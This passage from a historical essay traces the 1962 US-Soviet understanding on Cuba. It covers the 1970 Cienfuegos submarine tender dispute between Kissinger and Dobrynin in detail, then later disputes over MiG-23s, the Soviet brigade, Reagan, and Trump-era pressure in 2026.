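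Kissinger gave Vorontsov the American answer on 7 August. His staff had prepared excerpts from the 1962 letters for Nixon, but somebody wrote "Not going to Pres." on a copy, according to the source notes to *Soviet Military Buildup in Cuba and Crisis in Jordan*. So Nixon probably reaffirmed the understanding without reading its terms.

Kissinger told Vorontsov that Washington took the Soviet assurance to mean no offensive weapons of any kind, and no nuclear weapons, "on Cuban soil". The United States would not use military force to change Cuba's system of government. He did not repeat Kennedy's conditions about inspection and Cuba's conduct, so this promise was plainer than any Kennedy had given. He added, as a personal observation, that Soviet long-range aircraft were flying to Cuba increasingly often and that this might approach the limit of the understanding. He said the same of the Soviet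 fleet in the Caribbean, but in his record he called these remarks "not conditional but rather atmospheric". Moscow now had an American definition that referred to weapons on Cuban soil, but only a hint about ships.

### What the photographs showed

On 28 August, American analysts first noticed Soviet ships moving toward Cienfuegos. On 18 September, after new reconnaissance photographs, Kissinger told Nixon in *Recent Soviet Naval Activity in Cuba* that the Soviets were building a probable submarine base there. A tender lay next to four new mooring buoys in a deep basin, behind submarine nets. Two special-purpose barges, a landing ship and a tanker were also in the bay. The photographs showed two barracks, a wharf, a soccer field and a basketball court on Alcatraz Island, inside the bay.

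Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, pointed out that the site had soccer fields but no baseball fields, which suggested that it was for Soviet sailors and not Cubans. Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, dated all the work to between 15 August and 15 September. If he was right, construction began eight days after Kissinger's reassurance to Vorontsov, although Helms said the first evidence had come in the spring.

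Nixon wrote his reaction on the last page of Kissinger's memorandum. He wanted a "crash" report on what the CIA could do to irritate Castro and on new ways to boycott countries that dealt with him. Above all, he wanted to know how to put missiles in Turkey or a submarine base in the Black Sea, "anything which will give us some trading stock". His note does not show whether he knew about the Jupiter trade, which had removed earlier US missiles from Turkey.

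### Had Moscow broken the understanding?

On 19 September, Kissinger and a small group of senior officials first discussed whether the Soviets were violating an international understanding, and most doubted it. U. Alexis Johnson, the under secretary of state for political affairs, said that in 1962 the Americans had concentrated on land-based missiles and IL-28 bombers and on "really nothing else". Kissinger, who had gone through the record and talked to McCloy and McNamara, agreed. He raised the question of a violation and answered it himself with "Probably not." Only Moorer suggested that the Soviets might be in violation. Johnson and David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, remarked that the Soviets were doing what the United States did at its own forward bases, and Helms was surprised that they had not done it sooner.

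Nixon discussed the question with the National Security Council on 23 September. In the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Council*, he calls the 1962 understanding "nebulous" but says that nuclear weapons at Cienfuegos, on shore or on a tender, would violate it. Later he remarks that there was obviously no real understanding. Secretary of State William Rogers calls it "very fuzzy". Kissinger says that there had been only parallel statements, that the United States was not bound because the Soviets had never delivered inspection, and that it had given no further pledges. The minutes do not show him telling the council that six weeks earlier he had reaffirmed the promise not to use force. Nixon and his advisers were treating the understanding as binding on the Soviet Union but too vague to bind the United States.

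They also disagreed about how much the base mattered. Moorer said that with a larger fleet, Cienfuegos would give the Soviets the equivalent of ten to twelve extra missile submarines, because crews would spend less time crossing the Atlantic, and that submarines in the Gulf of Mexico could reach more of the central United States. Nixon and Kissinger thought the advantage marginal. Soviet missile submarines were already patrolling off the East Coast, and Moscow could add more whenever it chose. Kissinger was right that the base added little compared with the thousand or more missiles the Soviets by then had at home, but Moorer was describing what a finished base could do with a larger fleet. Kissinger asked why the Soviets would take such a risk for so little, and inferred that their reasons were political.

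The sharpest disagreement was about timing. Rogers said it would be "disastrous" for the story to break before the congressional elections in November. Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, thought it would break very soon, since members of Congress had already asked him about Cuba three times. He wanted Moscow to hear the American position first. Nixon decided to be calm in public and tough with the Soviets in private. He asked whether the United States could blockade Cuba or mine the harbour at Cienfuegos, and Moorer said it could. Nixon also wanted to stop restraining the Cuban exiles.

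According to the political scientist Patrick Haney's case study, *The Submarines of September*, Nixon and Kissinger disagreed over how to respond, though in the minutes the difference is mostly one of emphasis. Nixon feared that a belligerent public stance would force the Soviets to answer in kind, while Kissinger worried that a calm one would let them think Washington accepted the base. At a smaller meeting the next day, according to the State Department's record, Kissinger looked for a "happy medium" that would keep the public quiet and still "stir up the Soviets enough" to close the base. Packard was less sure what they were looking at, saying "we haven't seen submarines," and wanted more information.

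### The training exercise

Dobrynin had just returned from Moscow with a message for Nixon about a summit. Nixon refused to see him, telling Kissinger that he did not want to seem to "slobber over him" every time Dobrynin came back. Kissinger received the message himself on the morning of 25 September and did not mention Cienfuegos. That afternoon he called to arrange another meeting with Dobrynin to give him Nixon's reply. Just after the call, the Defense Department released full details of the Soviet activity. Officials had agreed to give out as little as possible, and Kissinger blamed a misunderstanding. The press had the story before any American had raised it with the Soviets, as Laird had feared.

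Dobrynin's face was "ashen" when he arrived at half past five. Kissinger told him that Nixon was willing in principle to hold a summit in 1971, and then turned to Cuba. He said the White House had no doubt that there was a base, but had deliberately implied to reporters that it did not yet know, so that the Soviets could withdraw without a public confrontation. It would view continued construction with "the utmost gravity". If the ships left, especially the tender, Washington would treat the matter as a training exercise and say no more about it. Kissinger said he was speaking "unofficially", and that the alternative was to move the dispute into official channels.

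This gave Moscow an account of events it could use, as Robert Kennedy's promise had given Khrushchev something to tell his colleagues. In 1962 the Soviets had kept an American concession quiet, and now the Americans were offering to do the same for a Soviet one.

Dobrynin asked whether Kissinger was saying that the base violated the understanding. Kissinger called this "a legalistic question". He said he believed it was a violation, but that Kennedy had taken the most drastic action in 1962, when there was no understanding. Whatever the understanding's phrasing, he said, its intent was "clearly not to replace land-based by sea-based missiles in Cuba".

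Moscow had a reasonable case on the wording, because the 1962 exchanges had dealt with weapons on the island and Kissinger had spoken of Cuban soil in August. Washington had not protested when Soviet warships, including a nuclear submarine, visited Cuba in July 1969, or when others called at Cienfuegos in May 1970. William Hyland, a Soviet specialist on Kissinger's staff, expected the Soviets to argue that these visits had set a precedent and that the Americans had known about them when they reaffirmed the understanding. The United States also kept tenders for its own missile submarines at Holy Loch in Scotland and Rota in Spain.

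Kissinger's argument from intent was stronger as policy than as a reading of the record. Kennedy had objected to missiles that could strike the United States from Cuba, and a submarine working out of a Cuban port could strike it too. He had also worried about a submarine base in November 1962, though the leaders' letters did not cover one. But six days before Kissinger made this argument to Dobrynin, he had agreed with his colleagues that the 1962 exchanges were about land-based weapons and that the Soviets were probably not violating them. He was telling Dobrynin what Washington would now insist the understanding meant, and Moscow was free to reject that interpretation.

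Hyland saw how weak the American position might look in public. In a memorandum to Kissinger on 25 September, he wrote that Cuba could hardly be denied the right to improve a port, or the Soviets the right to visit one. The tender and the nets were the only visible things that clearly tied the place to Soviet submarines. The United States would be "making a crisis over three barges and one submarine tender".

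### Moscow's answer

Nixon forbade officials to comment and left for Europe with Kissinger on 27 September. On the 29th, three Republican senators told the State Department that they wanted to support the administration but could not stay silent much longer without guidance. On 1 October Vorontsov raised the subject himself at lunch with Garthoff, then a State Department official, and said the Americans had no grounds for concern. When Garthoff said he hoped this meant there would be no base, Vorontsov replied that he had not said whether there would be one, and that Moscow would "explain fully" soon.

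The Soviets had already begun to pull back. Two of their ships, a salvage vessel and a landing ship, left Cienfuegos for home the day after Kissinger's warning. Soviet crews moved the tender from the deep basin to a pier and started no new construction.

Dobrynin handed over the Soviet note on 6 October, the day after Nixon's return. Moscow welcomed Nixon's assurance that the understanding remained "fully in force". It said it had done nothing in Cuba to contradict the understanding, and "that includes the area of the Cienfuegos port". It also said it would keep its side if the Americans kept theirs, and recalled its general dislike of military bases on foreign territory. Dobrynin added in person that Moscow could not promise its submarines would never call at Cuban ports, but said they would not call "in an operational capacity".

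The note ended by rejecting an American "right" to send nuclear submarines into the Black Sea, which Moscow said the 1936 convention on the straits forbade. Moscow said it was answering remarks Kissinger had made in his last conversation with Dobrynin. Kissinger's records of their two talks on 25 September do not mention the Black Sea, so he probably left something out. Nixon's idea of trading stock had apparently reached the Soviets, at least as an argument.

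Hyland read the note as a partial retreat. Moscow had not claimed a right to a base, which would have been its toughest possible answer. But it had reaffirmed the understanding on the basis of the status quo, and could keep using the new facilities for anything except missile submarines. He advised Kissinger to ask for one visible change, the removal of the tender, because without it the White House would struggle to explain to Congress why it had not used regular diplomatic channels.

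### What counted as a base?

Kissinger handed Dobrynin the American oral note on 9 October. The day before, Captain Robinson, who represented the Joint Chiefs on Kissinger's staff, had sent Kissinger a draft that the State Department's editors call "virtually identical" to the final text. Robinson had sorted Soviet activities in Cuba into those the United States should accept and those it should not, and left out of the draft any that would be hard to verify.

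| Treatment in the American draft | Soviet activity in Cuba |
|---|---|
| Ruled out | Handling or storing nuclear weapons ashore, or transferring them afloat; shore repair facilities for submarines, or for surface ships with nuclear-capable missiles; basing or long stays by tenders that could repair such vessels; communications facilities for submarines; visits by ballistic missile submarines |
| Unacceptable, but left out as hard to verify | Stockpiles of spare parts; provisioning; visiting repair technicians; crew rest and crew changes ashore |
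| Acceptable | Port visits by other vessels; new buoys and piers; dredging |

Under these criteria, the Soviets could have kept much of what had alarmed Washington. The buoys were acceptable, and so were the barracks and soccer field, because the Americans had left crew rest out of the criteria. The criteria mainly excluded the tender, because it could support submarines without any construction ashore.

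Robinson thought a ban on all submarines would be desirable, but he did not propose one. Soviet submarines armed with cruise missiles had visited several times in the previous eighteen months without an American protest, and complaining now might have made the note less believable. He reasoned that the Soviets would probably accept a ban on ballistic missile submarines because the American equivalent, the Polaris boats, visited no foreign ports except Rota and Holy Loch. His draft offered no explicit guarantee against invasion, but he warned that Moscow might ask for one in return for leaving Cienfuegos.

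Dobrynin was in a sour mood on 9 October. According to Kissinger's report to Nixon, *My Recent Conversations with Ambassador Dobrynin*, Dobrynin said that all senior Soviet officials thought relations were at their worst since the missile crisis, and that Moscow could if necessary wait six years until Nixon left office. But he objected only to the oral note's clause on communications facilities, and he said that TASS, the Soviet news agency, would soon deny any intention to build a base. Kissinger answered that Washington would judge Soviet actions by the criteria in its note. When Dobrynin began to say that the situation in Cuba was unclear, Kissinger told him that they both knew what was there.

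The tender left Cienfuegos the next day, and TASS published its denial on 13 October. According to the State Department's record, Kissinger told a small group of officials that morning that Nixon did not want them to suggest that the United States had forced the Soviets to back down, but also wanted to avoid stories "that there was nothing there". The officials could not do both, and that afternoon a Pentagon spokesman announced that the tender had gone and that the Soviets were therefore probably not building a submarine base. The State Department called the TASS statement positive.

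At the same meeting Alexis Johnson said it was "a major gain" that the Soviets now accepted that the 1962 agreement covered missile submarines, because "this had not been nailed down before". Johnson was more candid than Kissinger had been with Dobrynin, since there would have been nothing to gain if the 1962 understanding had already covered submarines. In October 1970 the two governments expanded the agreement while telling each other that they were only confirming it.

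### What Moscow accepted

Gromyko met Nixon at the White House on 22 October, ready to discuss Cuba. Nixon listed it among the day's topics but never returned to it. The next day, Dobrynin told Kissinger that Gromyko had been amazed, then delivered the statement Gromyko had brought. According to the State Department's record, the Soviet Union declared that it had no submarine base in Cuba, was not building a "military naval facility" and did not intend to have one. It also declared that it would strictly observe the 1962 understandings and was adding the exchanges since August to them.

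But Moscow refused to be bound by the American list. Dobrynin explained that the list was not reciprocal, because the Soviet Union had not sent Washington a list of the exile activities the United States could not support. The Soviets would still take the list "into serious consideration" when interpreting the word "base". They mainly wanted to protect occasional visits by ships and submarines, above all courtesy calls. Kissinger replied that the United States would not object to a ceremonial visit, but would object to one that used Cuban facilities, or Soviet facilities based in Cuba, to extend a vessel's range or time at sea. Dobrynin thought the words "military naval base" already covered such use.

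The two sides therefore shared a promise not to have a base and a rough idea of what "base" meant, but only the Americans considered themselves entitled to enforce the details. This was an advance on 1962, when neither government had a text about submarines, but it left room for dispute. When Dobrynin and Kissinger spoke on 23 October, the tender had left Cienfuegos but was still in Cuban waters. Kissinger said that a stay of more than a month was not a courtesy call, and Dobrynin said only that the tender would probably leave "in due time". The tender and several submarines later tested how far the promise went.

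Kissinger had kept most of the government out of these exchanges. On 14 October, Secretary of State Rogers complained to Nixon's chief of staff that Kissinger had been meeting Dobrynin about Cuba without telling him. According to the diary entry reproduced in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, Rogers said he had spoken to Dobrynin himself and "looked foolish because he didn't know". Yet Johnson, one of Rogers's own senior officials, had attended the meeting the day before at which Kissinger ordered that information on the exchanges stay in the room. Rogers did not know the terms on which his department was publicly calling the TASS statement positive.

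### A test, a misunderstanding or a minor matter?

The American papers on Soviet motives are guesses and cite no Soviet account of the decision. Hyland set out the main possibilities on 22 September. Moscow might have wanted only to show the flag and please Castro. It might have wanted a second crisis to strain Washington while the Middle East was in turmoil. Or it might have been extending its naval presence step by step, having seen that the Americans did not object to its earlier visits. Kissinger used much of this analysis in a paper for Nixon, and added that Moscow might have wanted something to trade for American forward bases in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which were due to resume in November. He doubted this because the existing offer suited the Soviets well.

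Hyland and Kissinger both preferred the step-by-step explanation, which they called a test of expansionism. Hyland predicted that the Soviets would "bristle and bargain" but would withdraw if Washington let them do it quietly, and they did almost exactly that. The forecast's success is weaker evidence about Soviet motives than it seems, because a government that had honestly misjudged what it was allowed to do would also have withdrawn quietly.

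Kissinger's stronger charge was deceit. He told Dobrynin that Nixon considered the August approach, followed by construction, "an act of bad faith", and his paper called the threat to Cuba a "flimsy pretext". The timing does look bad, since Moscow must have planned the tender's voyage before or soon after Vorontsov's visit. But the exile threat was real. The FBI warned of a plot against a Soviet tanker the day after Vorontsov came, and Viron Vaky, Kissinger's adviser on Latin America, counted three or four raids since May by a single exile group in Miami. A government planning a surprise in Cuba would also have had little reason to draw the White House's attention there first. Hyland later called the August note "a form of reinsurance", which is a better explanation. Before putting more into the island, the Soviets would have wanted to know that Washington still felt bound not to invade.

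The case for a misunderstanding rests largely on what Washington had and had not said. On 16 September, two days before the report on Cienfuegos, Helmut Sonnenfeldt, another member of Kissinger's staff, wrote to Kissinger about the Middle East. He feared that American officials, especially in election years, gave Moscow the impression that it could do things Washington would later treat as intolerable. He thought this might have happened before the missile crisis, but admitted that the theory was hard to prove. Kissinger's remarks to Vorontsov in August fit this pattern well, since he had mentioned Soviet ships but attached no condition to them.

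Garthoff later argued that Kissinger had made too much of the episode, and the military evidence largely supports him. American officials judged in *Status of Soviet Submarine Support Facilities at Cienfuegos, Cuba* (November 1970) that the tender could resupply nuclear submarines and make minor repairs but could not handle ballistic missiles. It offered less support than the Polaris boats had at Holy Loch, and would mostly have helped attack submarines, which hunt other vessels, to stay on station longer. The officials had no firm evidence that the Soviets intended to establish a base, and knew of no Soviet submarines in or near the Caribbean. Kissinger nonetheless still described the episode in his later foreword as the building of "a Soviet nuclear submarine base".

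*Cool Hand Nuke* (Crall and Martin 2012) draws the opposite lesson from the same calm. It argues that Kennedy's government narrowed its choices in the 1962 missile crisis by immediately calling it a crisis, while Nixon's never did so over Cienfuegos and was equally successful. The comparison is useful, but the paper also claims that Cienfuegos had "graver potential consequences", which is hard to accept given the November assessment. Nixon could stay quiet partly because he thought the base would give the Soviets only a marginal advantage. He also did not fully control how quietly the matter was handled, because the Pentagon had published the details before Kissinger spoke to Dobrynin.

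An Ohio State University thesis, *Confrontation Confidential* (2023), instead attributes the quiet American response chiefly to the emerging détente, then to Nixon's habit of linking foreign problems to one another and to domestic politics, and finally to Kissinger's use of the episode to undermine rivals. The documents support all three explanations. Kissinger delivered the warning and the offer of a summit in the same conversation, Nixon and Rogers worried openly about the elections, and Rogers learned of the talks too late. Détente probably mattered less in September than the thesis suggests, because Nixon was then also asking about mines and a blockade.

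Moscow was most likely testing, cautiously, a part of the understanding that really was unclear. Soviet leaders can hardly have expected Washington to welcome a submarine tender in Cuba, but they had good reason to think that nobody had forbidden it. Once Kissinger told them that the United States did forbid it, they gave way quickly, and they lost little by doing so because he had offered to call the deployment an exercise. The thesis's claim that the United States "compelled" the Soviet Union to abandon the base fairly describes the outcome at Cienfuegos itself, but it overstates what Washington had secured by the end of October, when the tender was still in Cuban waters. As the thesis itself recounts, the limits on tenders came out of further negotiations that lasted until May 1971.

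## Did the understanding hold under new leaders and new weapons?

Since 1962, through eleven presidents after Kennedy, Moscow has not put missiles back in Cuba and the United States has not invaded. In that sense the understanding held, but the two governments kept quarrelling over what it covered. The Soviets usually gave an assurance and kept whatever Washington had complained about, with the submarine tender as the main exception. By the end of 2026 President Donald Trump was talking openly about using force against Cuba, and neither Washington nor Moscow appears to have brought up Kennedy's promise.

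### The tender comes back

The tender that left Cienfuegos on 10 October 1970 went to Mariel, west of Havana, instead of going home, and later returned to Cienfuegos. On 4 January 1971 Nixon told television interviewers that servicing nuclear submarines "either in Cuba or from Cuba" would violate the understanding. The words "from Cuba" covered a tender that sailed out of a Cuban port and met submarines at sea. That winter or soon after, Time magazine reported that, although Nixon said he was not worried, there was evidence that the crisis had "merely been postponed".

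In February a Soviet nuclear-powered attack submarine called at Cienfuegos. Late that month Kissinger summoned Dobrynin to the White House and, by his own account in the State Department's record, behaved in a "deliberately aloof but correct manner". He handed over a sheet of paper stating that the tender had been in or near Cuba for 125 of the last 166 days, which did not fit "the letter or the intent" of the Soviet assurances. Dobrynin asked whether this was a personal note or a message from the president. Kissinger told him to treat it as an oral note from Nixon, and Dobrynin pocketed it without comment.

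Kissinger had a good case that the tender was doing more than visiting, since it had spent three quarters of its time around Cuba for more than five months. But his note also described a stricter understanding than Moscow had accepted. He wrote that the Soviet Union would make only occasional courtesy or ceremonial visits with ships that could carry offensive weapons or service the ships that did. In October Dobrynin had promised only to take the American list into consideration.

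The two men then discussed arms control, Berlin, the Middle East and Vietnam. In his draft letter on limiting missiles, Kissinger reused a method from the Cuban dispute, in which Washington would privately tell Moscow which activities it would regard as suspicious. This time the Soviets could give Washington their own list. Kissinger may have learned from Dobrynin's complaint in October that the Cuban list was one-sided.

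The last round came in May. On the 20th Washington and Moscow announced progress in the arms talks. The next day Kissinger saw a TASS announcement that a Soviet submarine and an auxiliary vessel would visit Cuba. He told Dobrynin that the timing had "infuriated the President", but the State Department's editors have found no evidence that Kissinger had mentioned the TASS announcement to Nixon by then.

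Dobrynin answered that nobody had planned the coincidence. He said the defence ministry decided such movements, and the Politburo, as the Soviet party's ruling committee was now called, monitored nuclear submarines but not conventional ships. Nuclear submarine operations in the Caribbean, he said, had been "severely curtailed". He added that when he was last in Moscow, Soviet officers had been outraged by the understanding, because they thought that if they accepted any limit, the Americans would keep pressing until no Soviet operations in the Caribbean were left. Dobrynin had an interest in saying this, since it helped him ask Kissinger to complain less. But the officers' fear was reasonable, because in eight months Kissinger had moved from objecting to a base to objecting to a ship.

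Dobrynin also gave Kissinger the clearest statement of the limit so far. He said both sides understood that the Soviet navy could not use Cuba to service nuclear submarines or any others carrying offensive weapons. He made no such promise about other submarines, or about a tender that did not service the prohibited ones. He hinted that he would have tried to stop the visit if TASS had not already announced it. *Confrontation Confidential* dates the end of the negotiations to that month and credits them with restricting the tenders. In Kissinger's record, however, the restriction is only a remark by an ambassador, and the conversation ends with "We left matters at this point."

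The Soviets used the leeway the understanding left them. In the spring of 1972, shortly before Nixon went to Moscow to sign the first agreements limiting strategic arms, a Golf-class submarine, diesel-powered but armed with ballistic missiles, called at Nipe Bay in eastern Cuba. Another visited Havana in 1974. The American note of October 1970 had ruled out visits by any ballistic missile submarine, but Washington did not publicly object to either visit. The Soviets never sent one of their nuclear-powered ballistic missile submarines, the kind Admiral Moorer had worried about, and Cienfuegos did not become a permanent submarine base.

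### Fighter-bombers in 1978

In the spring of 1978 the Soviet Union began sending Cuba MiG-23s, fast jets that came in several versions. Some versions were interceptors, and others could attack targets on the ground, possibly with nuclear weapons. When the American press reported the deliveries that autumn, President Jimmy Carter resumed the reconnaissance flights over Cuba that he had stopped when he took office.

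Carter's officials questioned Moscow privately. At a press conference on 30 November, Carter said the Soviets had assured him that no arms shipments to Cuba had violated the 1962 agreement or would do so, and that Washington would watch carefully. Early in 1979 the administration concluded that it had no evidence of nuclear-capable aircraft on the island, and the planes stayed.

By Kennedy's standard, Carter could have demanded more. Kennedy had made Khrushchev remove even the obsolete IL-28 bombers, and a MiG-23 built for ground attack could also reach Florida. Carter's officials asked instead whether the MiG-23s in Cuba could deliver nuclear weapons. That was a sensible question, but it narrowed the meaning of "offensive weapons" without any negotiation. It was also hard to answer, because photographs do not show the wiring that lets a plane carry a nuclear bomb, so Carter had to rely partly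 on Soviet assurances.

### The brigade of 1979

In August 1979 American intelligence analysts concluded that the Soviet Union had a combat brigade of two to three thousand men in Cuba. Frank Church, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and faced a difficult re-election in Idaho, announced this himself on 30 August and demanded that the troops leave. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, said he would not be satisfied with the status quo, and Carter called it "not acceptable".

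Vance spent much of September in private talks with Dobrynin and Gromyko, who told him that the unit was a training centre, that it had been in Cuba since 1962, and that nothing had changed. American officials searched old intelligence reports and found that the Soviets were largely right about the date. They also had to concede that the 1962 understanding did not cover ground troops. Kennedy had wanted the Soviet troops out, but he had told his advisers that he would rather accept them than formally promise not to invade Cuba.

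On 1 October 1979 Carter told Americans on television that Moscow had assured him it would not enlarge its brigade in Cuba or change the unit's function. He announced more surveillance and a new military headquarters at Key West, and the brigade stayed where it was. The dispute delayed the Senate's debate on SALT II, the second treaty limiting strategic arms, and contributed to the treaty's failure. But the treaty was already in trouble, and Carter asked the Senate to put it aside after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December.

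The dispute shows an unusual drawback of leaving a bargain unwritten. With an agreed text, Carter's staff could have learned in an afternoon that the troops were allowed. Instead, the president and the secretary of state took public positions before discovering that Kennedy had decided the matter, more or less by default, seventeen years earlier. The understanding also worked against Washington, because once the question became whether the 1962 bargain forbade the brigade, the Soviets could credibly say that it did not.

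### Reagan's charge

Ronald Reagan took office in 1981 determined to stop Cuba from helping left-wing rebels in Central America. Alexander Haig, his first secretary of state, spoke of "going to the source", meaning Cuba, and pressed for military measures. The Pentagon opposed them, and Reagan did not take Haig's advice. Haig met the Cuban vice president, Carlos Rafael Rodríguez, secretly in Mexico City that November, but they settled nothing.

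In September 1983 Reagan said publicly that the Soviets and Cubans had "abrogated" the 1962 agreement "many times" by bringing in weapons that could only be called offensive. If he believed this, he had grounds to declare the United States free of its pledge not to invade Cuba. He could also have cited Kennedy's November 1962 condition that Cuba not export aggression. He did neither, and he did not demand that Moscow remove particular weapons. A month later he invaded Grenada, a much smaller Caribbean island, where American troops fought armed Cuban construction workers.

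That autumn Moscow had its strongest reason in twenty years to put missiles back in Cuba. The United States was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and they could reach Soviet territory in minutes. Soviet leaders had threatened to put the United States in a similar position. When the deployment began, Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, said he would respond in part by moving missile submarines closer to American shores, which he could do without using Cuba.

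The Soviets had also stopped offering to fight for Cuba. Raúl Castro, Cuba's defence minister and Fidel's brother, disclosed in 1993 that Soviet leaders had told him in the early 1980s that they could not go to war for a country so far away. The Cubans kept this secret at the time because Washington might have concluded that it could attack.

### After the Soviet Union

In September 1991 Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, announced in Moscow, with US Secretary of State James Baker beside him, that he would withdraw the training brigade. He had not consulted Castro, who had also been left out of the 1962 bargain. Cuba demanded that the United States leave Guantánamo in return, and the United States refused. The brigade's last soldiers left in 1993. Russia kept an electronic listening station near Havana until Vladimir Putin closed it about a decade later.

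In 1995 the State Department still wrote that the Soviet commitments applied to Russia. For years neither government had much cause to ask whether Moscow agreed. In January 2022, as Russia massed troops around Ukraine, Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov declined to rule out sending forces to Cuba or Venezuela if talks with Washington failed. Russia sent no missiles, but if it had felt firmly bound to keep offensive weapons out of Cuba, it would probably have said so.

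On 12 June 2024 four Russian vessels sailed into Havana, including a frigate and the *Kazan*, a nuclear-powered submarine that can fire long-range cruise missiles. Cuba said beforehand that none carried nuclear weapons. American officials called such visits routine and said they saw no threat, though the US Navy shadowed the ships and sent a submarine to Guantánamo. The Russian vessels left after five days.

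Nixon's officials would have had little objection to such a short port call. Their 1970 list ruled out ballistic missile submarines, but Captain Robinson had chosen not to ask for a ban on submarines with cruise missiles. Modern cruise missiles fly much farther and more accurately than those on the Soviet submarines that visited Cuba in 1970, so a submarine in Havana harbour could now strike deep inside the United States with a conventional warhead. Neither government used the visit to discuss what "offensive weapons" should now mean.

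### Threats of force in 2026

Trump's pressure on Cuba in 2026 began with its fuel supply. On 3 January American forces seized Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, which had long been Cuba's main supplier of oil. At the end of the month the White House published an order threatening tariffs on countries that sold oil to Cuba, and the Russian foreign ministry condemned it within days, according to Xinhua's *Russia condemns US restrictions on Cuba, rejects unilateral sanctions* (2026). The Supreme Court struck down the legal authority for the tariffs. The administration then imposed new sanctions in May and November on foreigners who do business with the island, according to Bickerton's *Trump Says Cuba Will ‘Soon’ Be Free*. A United Nations commission expects Cuba's economy to shrink by 10.3 percent in 2026.

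Sergei Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, has called this a naval blockade as well as an embargo. AiF's *Лавров* (2026) reported on 26 September that he had urged Washington to lift both. Sanctions on oil sellers do not break Kennedy's promise not to invade Cuba. American warships stopping tankers would come closer to a breach, because Kennedy's letter also promised to end the 1962 quarantine, though only the measures "now in effect".

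In July LaPorta and Brennan, in *Senior defense officials looking at Cuba military options*, reported for CBS News that military options against Cuba included an air assault by the 101st Airborne Division. In August the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that Washington was considering every option, including military action, according to the Russian broadcaster Vesti. On 25 September CBS News' *U.S. military lays groundwork for potential action around Cuba* described an internal message asking whether the Army Reserve could supply military police, medical staff and other support units to Southern Command, which covers Latin America. The message did not name Cuba. The article said the military might need some units in 90 to 120 days. Counted from the date of the report, that would be late December 2026 to late January 2027.

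Trump's own statements have pointed in different directions:

- On 26 September he told reporters that the two countries would reach an agreement and that he saw no need for military means, as Guevara (2026), in *Trump Criticizes Cuba's Dire Situation, Rules Out Military Action*, reported.
- On 23 October, at a rally in Florida, he imagined a warship stopping just off the Cuban coast on its way home from the war with Iran. The Cubans would surrender and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, would go in to finish the deal, according to Marquez (2026), in *Trump Proposes Sending Marco Rubio to Negotiate Deal with Cuba*.
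- On 12 November the radio host Hugh Hewitt asked him about a short military campaign, and he said he would certainly consider one. Delgado (2026), in *Trump Considers Possible Military Action Against Cuba*, also has him saying that he wants to settle the Cuban question before he leaves office.

Congress has not stopped him from ordering an attack. In April, senators tried and failed to limit his power to use force against Cuba, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cuba Says It Poses No Threat as Rubio Warns of Foreign Influence* (2026).

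Russia's protests have been frequent and mild. In February Putin told the Cuban foreign minister that the new restrictions were "unacceptable" (Reuters, *Putin meets Cuban foreign minister in Moscow, says US restrictions are 'unacceptable'*, 2026). The same day his spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said Moscow and Washington had not discussed Cuba (Reuters, *Moscow did not discuss Cuba with Washington, Kremlin says*, 2026). In June a Russian reporter asked Maria Zakharova, the foreign ministry spokeswoman, about an American invasion. She offered political and diplomatic support and whatever material aid Russia could manage, but did not mention 1962 or a military response (Ustyantseva, Lenta.ru, *МИД России ответил на вопрос о готовности помочь Кубе в случае вторжения*, 2026).

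Invoking the 1962 promise would have suited that question well. Moscow may have avoided the subject because the promise came with a Russian obligation that Ryabkov had left in doubt in 2022. Russia has also been at war since that year with Ukraine, to which it gave security assurances in 1994, so it is badly placed to criticize others for breaking promises. Or the Kremlin may regard the 1962 promise as dead. Washington's silence is easier to understand, since an administration weighing an attack has no reason to remind people of an old promise not to attack. Either government could have raised the matter privately after Peskov's denial in February.

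Little has changed since mid-November. Mamaev (2026), in *МИД России направил США обращение по блокаде Кубы*, reported on the 13th that Ryabkov had called for an immediate end to the blockade in a telephone call with his Cuban counterpart. RT's *Россия потребовала от США немедленно отменить блокаду Кубы* (2026) carried the same demand on the 17th. On the 30th the Madrid newspaper ABC reported that Trump was weighing an air assault with thousands of troops. Ashalem de Andres (2026), in *Trump weighing air assault on Cuba involving thousands of troops*, summarises the ABC report and adds that neither Trump nor the Pentagon had authorised an attack. Much of the report matches what CBS had reported in July and September, so it is weak evidence of new planning.

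On 4 December Trump said at a defence conference in California that Cuba would soon be free and that its leaders wanted a deal. "It's going to happen," he said of Cuba's freedom. Cuba's senior diplomat in Washington, however, has said that the two sides are in touch but have not begun formal negotiations, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Cuba denies formal US negotiations as Donald Trump tightens pressure on Havana*.

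### How much did the promise do?

The promise probably explains only a small part of why the United States did not invade Cuba. Kennedy avoided an invasion in October 1962, before he had promised anything, and his generals expected about 18,500 American casualties in the first ten days of fighting, even if no nuclear weapons were used. His successors faced a large Cuban army with Soviet arms and, until the early 1990s, Soviet soldiers whom an invasion would have killed. From 1965 to 1973 the United States was also fighting in Vietnam. In September 1970 Nixon's advisers told one another that the understanding did not bind the United States, but they discussed mines and a blockade, not a landing.

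The Soviet Union, which had received Kennedy's promise not to invade Cuba, dissolved in 1991, and its troops on the island went home. Yet five presidents in a row, from Bill Clinton to Joe Biden, left Cuba alone militarily. When Cuban fighters shot down two small planes flown by Florida-based exiles in 1996, killing four men, Clinton responded with sanctions. Presidents mostly thought Cuba was not worth a war, as they had for much of the Cold War, and this explains their restraint better than fear of Moscow or loyalty to Kennedy's word. The promise lasted partly because they did not want to invade anyway.

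The understanding did more to keep Soviet weapons out, though other causes mattered too. Moscow needed Cuba less once it had enough missiles at home and at sea, as Andropov's choice in 1983 suggests. Soviet leaders also remembered how close to war the first deployment had brought them, and American planes would probably have found a second one. These causes explain why there was no missile base, but not why the Soviet navy, which resented the limits by Dobrynin's account, kept its tenders from servicing nuclear submarines in Cuban ports. A tender was cheap and useful, and American tenders were doing the same work in Scotland and Spain. Without the understanding, Kissinger could still have threatened Moscow in 1970, but he would have had to explain why the Soviet Union could not do what the United States was doing.

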